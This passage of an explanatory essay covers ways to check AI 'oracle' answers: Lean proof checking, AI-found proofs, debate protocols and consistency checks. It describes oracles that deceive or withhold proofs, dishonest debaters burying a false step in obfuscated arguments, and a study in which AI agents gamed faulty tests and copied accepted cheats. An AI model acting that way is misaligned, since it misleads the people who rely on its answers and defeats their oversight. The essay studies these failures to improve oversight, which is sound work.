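| "How many new cases will the registry list in March?" | Events | The ministry has to decide before March, and the forecast may change the number |
| "Should we close the schools?" | People's judgment | People may be unable to judge the argument |

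A small change in a question's wording can make the answer much harder to check. If the ministry asks for the shortest route instead of one under eight hours, anyone can still add up the driving times, but the total won't show whether a shorter route exists. Checking every possible route would mean comparing about 8 × 10⁴⁷ orders in which to visit the 40 clinics.

Waiting to see what happens is a slow way to check an oracle's estimates of rare dangers. Suppose the oracle gives each of 20 new drugs a 1% chance of a serious side effect, and the true chance is 5%. There is a 36% chance that none of the drugs will have one. If so, the results will give no sign that the oracle underestimated the risk.

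Most practical questions have parts that need different kinds of checking. A plan for an epidemic includes a budget that an accountant can add up, a forecast that people can eventually test against the registry's records, and a choice between infections and lost schooling that people have to judge. The ministry can ask about each part separately and rely on judgment only for the parts it cannot check another way.

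### How a computer checks a proof

People can most safely rely on answers they couldn't have found in mathematics. A proof checker is a program that reads a proof in a formal language and confirms that every step follows from axioms, definitions or earlier steps according to fixed rules. For example, we can define addition with two rules, where next(*b*) means the number after *b*:

*a* + 0 = *a*

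*a* + next(*b*) = next(*a* + *b*)

A proof that 2 + 2 = 4 then goes like this:

2 + 2 = 2 + next(1) = next(2 + 1) = next(2 + next(0)) = next(next(2 + 0)) = next(next(2)) = next(3) = 4.

Each step of the proof applies one of the rules or the definition of a number. The checker only has to compare patterns, so a fairly simple program can check a proof that took great intelligence to find.

The best-known checker today is Lean. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer code was correct, according to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity. Writing formal proofs used to be very laborious. In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, Sarma and Hay (2017) described it as often harder than the most rigorous pure mathematics. They wanted researchers to connect proof checkers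 to computer algebra systems, which solve equations and which they regarded as primitive mathematical oracles. One of their concerns was that a powerful oracle could secretly carry out a plan through answers that are hard to verify.

AI now does much of the work. Computational Complexity notes that mathematicians can now have AI write the Lean code, and that Anthropic's complete formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem drew little attention.

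People who rely on a checked proof still have to trust the checker, the axioms and the formal statement of the theorem. One reader of the blog thought that bugs in Lean were rare enough to matter only in examples designed to exploit them. Another replied that an unsupervised swarm of AI agents might produce such examples. This is a reasonable worry about a deceptive oracle, but people can run the proof through two checkers written by different programmers, and the oracle would then have to find a flaw in both.

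### An oracle that only proves theorems

A dialogue on LessWrong describes an oracle that tries to prove a theorem people have chosen in advance. It works in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a system of axioms that can support nearly all ordinary mathematics. A verifier checks the proof and outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't. Thermite then destroys the verifier. No person reads the proof, so the oracle can't use it to persuade anyone.

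A 1 means that the theorem has a proof, whatever the oracle's goals. A 0 is much less informative, because the theorem might be false, impossible to prove from these axioms or too hard for the oracle, or the oracle might have withheld a proof. An oracle with goals could therefore still influence mathematicians a little by choosing which theorems to prove.

One character in the dialogue accepts that the system might be safe but calls it useless. He says that researchers at MIRI rarely know which theorem they want to prove, because most of their work is thinking up theorems. With such an oracle, their field might have been a week or a month ahead. The oracle would be more useful if it could suggest theorems, but then it could also influence the design of future AI. Arbital similarly concludes that nobody can see how to save the world with such a system.

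An oracle could be very valuable without saving the world. For example, the ministry could ask for a proof that the software in its hospitals' drug pumps never exceeds the dose a doctor has set. But the objection is right about most of the ministry's questions, such as "Should we close the schools?", which a proof can't settle. The ministry could ask instead for a proof that closing them keeps cases below 10,000 in a particular mathematical model of the epidemic. It would then know for certain what happens in the model, but not whether the model resembles the epidemic.

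### Does the theorem mean what people think it means?

In 2026, AI systems began to prove theorems that mathematicians had sought for decades. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 AI agents settled a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. They proved that a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time. The agents took about 88 hours to find the proof, and another model took 17 hours to write it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, and verify it. Nobody had to read the 2.7 million messages the agents had exchanged to trust the result. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence that the proof was correct.

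The official problem has four versions, and OpenAI's system settled the two that allow an outside force. Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster proved in November, with heavy use of AI, a separate theorem that the fluid can blow up without one, as the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Someone who heard only that the equations "blow up" might think OpenAI's result covered the unforced case too.

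A formal statement can also be wrong in ways that are harder to notice. In Lean, dividing a number by zero gives zero, a convention that keeps the rules simple. Suppose the ministry asks for a proof that every district has fewer than 500 patients per clinic. A district with 10,000 patients and no clinics meets this condition, because 10,000 / 0 = 0. The checker would correctly accept the proof, but the theorem would not be what the ministry meant. This is the same problem as with literal questions, except that few people can read Lean. The reader who played down bugs in Lean thought a wrongly written statement was more likely to cause an invalid result.

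Mathematicians can reduce the risk by keeping the statement of a theorem short. On November 24, OpenAI released a proof about how much work it takes to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. With the school method, doubling the width and height of the grids multiplies the work by 8. OpenAI's system proved that the best possible methods multiply it by about 4.8, because the work grows as the size to the power 9/4. The paper is 111 pages long, but Andreas Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the formal statement is in a short, readable file, and that a tool called Comparator can check that the Lean proof establishes exactly that statement. A person therefore only has to judge the short file.

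Maier noticed in that file that the formal statement doesn't allow division, while the paper's main theorem covers methods that use it. A result from 1973 shows that excluding division doesn't change the 9/4 for most number systems, but the Lean check doesn't cover the paper's exact minimum for the number of operations. Others can repeat the check. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports that the group Go Check Yourself rebuilt the Lean proof and that two separate checkers accepted it.

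OpenAI's papers without a formal proof have been less reliable. Maier reports that the company withdrew three algebraic geometry papers in October after somebody found a sign error. Readers should therefore base their trust in each of these papers on how much of it a machine has checked rather than on who produced it.

### Knowing that something is true without knowing why

A checked proof can leave people with a fact they can't explain. Tao ranked three results from November by how well mathematicians understood them. The first, on a simpler version of the fluid equations, came with a proof that people could read. The second, a paper on fluids without an outside force, was "technically human-readable" but needed more work. The third was a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. It was enormous and existed only in Lean. Aaronson now presumes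 that proofs from OpenAI and Anthropic are correct, because both companies have repeatedly backed up their results with Lean. But he thinks people might need years to understand them.

Even a paper's publisher can miss a major result in it. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *New Scientist* report that Ryan Williams of MIT and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University found another major result in the matrix paper that OpenAI hadn't pointed out. It shows that circuits for testing whether all the items in a list are different must grow faster than the list does. Zamir called the paper "poorly written, long and obfuscated." The checker had no way to identify which of the paper's thousands of steps would interest readers.

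People can sometimes safely rely on an answer they don't understand. An engineer who needs to know that a program will never crash can rely on the proof without following it. Understanding matters more when people have to decide where a result applies. Maier points out that the matrix theorem won't speed up practical computing, because it describes how the number of operations grows for ever larger matrices. Someone who knew only the headline might expect faster software.

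Understanding also helps people decide what to ask next. Five days before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Tao (2026) warned that a solution generated mainly by AI could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. People can recover some of the lost understanding by working through the results afterwards. After OpenAI published its faster matrix multiplication method in October, several mathematicians found their own proofs, and Shpilka (2026) wrote an explanation for others, *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

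### Debate between two systems

The answers to most of the ministry's hardest questions have no formal proof. *AI safety via debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposes another way to check them. Two AI systems defend opposing answers, taking turns to make short statements, and a person decides which was more truthful and useful. Only one system can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The researchers hope that lies are harder to defend than to refute.

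*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one system writes a large change to a program and another, the critic, looks for faults. The critic says that one function returns the wrong value. The writer goes through the function step by step, and the critic disputes a step that relies on a library of existing code. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library is in use. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

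A game shows why debate is powerful in theory. Suppose one system claims that White can force a win within 40 moves, and Black has 30 possible replies to each move. A written proof would have to cover up to 30⁴⁰, or about 10⁵⁹, sequences of replies. In a debate, one system plays White, the other plays Black, and the judge watches a single game. If both play perfectly, White wins within 40 moves only if the claim is true.

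The 2018 theorem generalizes this example. Suppose the judge's work can grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge can use one system's argument to settle the questions in a class called NP, whose "yes" answers have proofs that are quick to check. A debate between perfect players lets the same judge settle every question in PSPACE. That class includes any question a computer could answer with memory limited in the same way, even if the calculation took longer than the age of the universe.

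Real debaters can't find every error, and a dishonest one can exploit this. Suppose it supports a false conclusion with 100 claims, one of them false, and makes each claim about as hard to check as factoring a 600-digit number. Its opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the false claim. A random guess has a 1% chance of being right. The judge can't accept the opponent's word that there is a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could make the same complaint about a sound argument. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments arose in earlier experiments without anyone setting out to produce them.

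Their reply is a different set of rules:

1. One system, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims.
2. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability.
3. The prover picks a probability that it considers wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The two repeat the process on that claim until a person can judge what is left.

The estimator can give doubtful claims low probabilities instead of having to find the false one. The prover then has to identify a probability that is wrong. A prover that has hidden a mistake where neither system can find it can't do this reliably, so the estimator wins.

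Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using about as much computation as the prover. An honest prover can also win if it has an argument whose parts it can solve and whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of those parts.

This condition excludes many correct arguments. Like the 100-step plan described earlier, a conclusion that needs all of 100 independent claims to be true has a 37% chance of holding if each claim is 99% likely to be true, and a 5% chance if each is 97% likely. A conclusion that needs any 60 of the claims is almost certain in both cases. The rules therefore suit a conclusion that rests on many overlapping pieces of evidence, but not a long plan in which every step has to work. When an argument is too delicate, the estimator can win even if the conclusion is true, which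 is the safer kind of mistake if doing nothing is acceptable for the ministry.

The definition of this condition in an earlier version of the paper caused an error in the main theorem, which three of the paper's authors found and corrected. Even researchers who study how to check arguments can publish a faulty one, which is another reason to use a proof checker where possible.

### Do debates help real judges?

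Experiments have given mixed results. In the 2018 paper, a program acting as the judge had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were picked at random and 88.9% of the time when two debaters chose them.

Later experiments used human judges. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that people were no more accurate when they saw arguments for two competing answers than when they saw none. The next year, Julian Michael and colleagues tried longer debates in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Judges who hadn't read a story answered questions about it after following a debate between two people who had. They were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

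Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models instead of people as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges reached 88% accuracy with the debates and 60% without them, while weaker models acting as judges reached 76% and 48%. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested weaker models as judges on a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. When the debaters and the judge had the same information, debate didn't consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone.

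In the most successful experiments, the judges had not seen the text, and a debater could help by quoting the right passage. The minister may have all the documents but be unable to understand them, so these results are better evidence that debate can bring out hidden facts than that it can make up for a difference in intelligence. Debate also relies on people to judge the last small point correctly, so a mistake that everyone shares can still decide the outcome.

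### Asking one oracle the same thing in different ways

The ministry can also look for contradictions. Suppose the oracle gives a 30% chance of more than 10,000 cases in March and a 35% chance of more than 20,000. Whenever there are more than 20,000 cases, there are also more than 10,000, so at least one of these probabilities is wrong. The ministry can tell this without waiting for March or knowing anything about epidemics.

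Consistency checks can find faults even in systems that are better than any person at a task. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr found that a superhuman chess program sometimes gave opposite evaluations of positions equivalent under the rules. They also found that GPT-4 sometimes forecast that a sports record would get worse over time, which a record can't do.

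If an oracle's answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but consistent answers can be wrong too. An oracle that wrongly treats a waterborne disease as foodborne can give consistent answers about kitchens, markets and wells. A human simulator that always reports what experts would conclude can also pass a consistency check if the experts' views are consistent. Keeping a false story consistent also gets easier as systems become more capable, so passing becomes weaker evidence of honesty.

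### Why several oracles can agree and still be wrong

If the ministry doesn't trust one oracle, it can put the same question to three. Suppose each is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are independent. All three will be right on 72.9% of questions and all three wrong on 0.1%, so when they agree, the chance that they are wrong is about 0.14%.

Now suppose that each oracle is still wrong on 10% of questions, but on 8% of questions all three make the same mistake because they learned the same false theory. When they agree, the chance that they are wrong is about 8.5%, so asking two more oracles has hardly helped. If all three agree on one question, the ministry can't tell from their answers which of the two situations it is in.

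Different models are likely to make the same mistakes because their developers train them on much of the same text, use similar methods and reward answers that similar people like. Some developers also train models on the outputs of other models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

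Disagreement is therefore more useful to the ministry than agreement. If one oracle gives water as the main cause and another gives food, at least one is wrong, and the ministry knows where to investigate. The ministry can make disagreement more likely by using systems with different training data, though the best oracles may have the most similar training.

The ministry should also keep the oracles from seeing one another's answers. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents to test how they influence one another. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. An agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

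When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could look at their teammates' earlier code, labeled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Models differed greatly, however. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Cheating spread even when it was caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated too. Warnings from honest teammates worked better. When one agent cheated and nobody objected, 61 of 80 others followed. After one warning 12 did, and after two warnings 2 did. But when the cheat was labeled as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

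These results show that several systems can settle on the same bad answer because they have seen it succeed. The percentages don't measure how often oracles would copy one another's answers about an epidemic, because these were programming tasks and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. The ministry should still get an answer from every oracle before it shows any of them the others' work. If it then asks them to criticize one another, it shouldn't reveal which answer its officials prefer.
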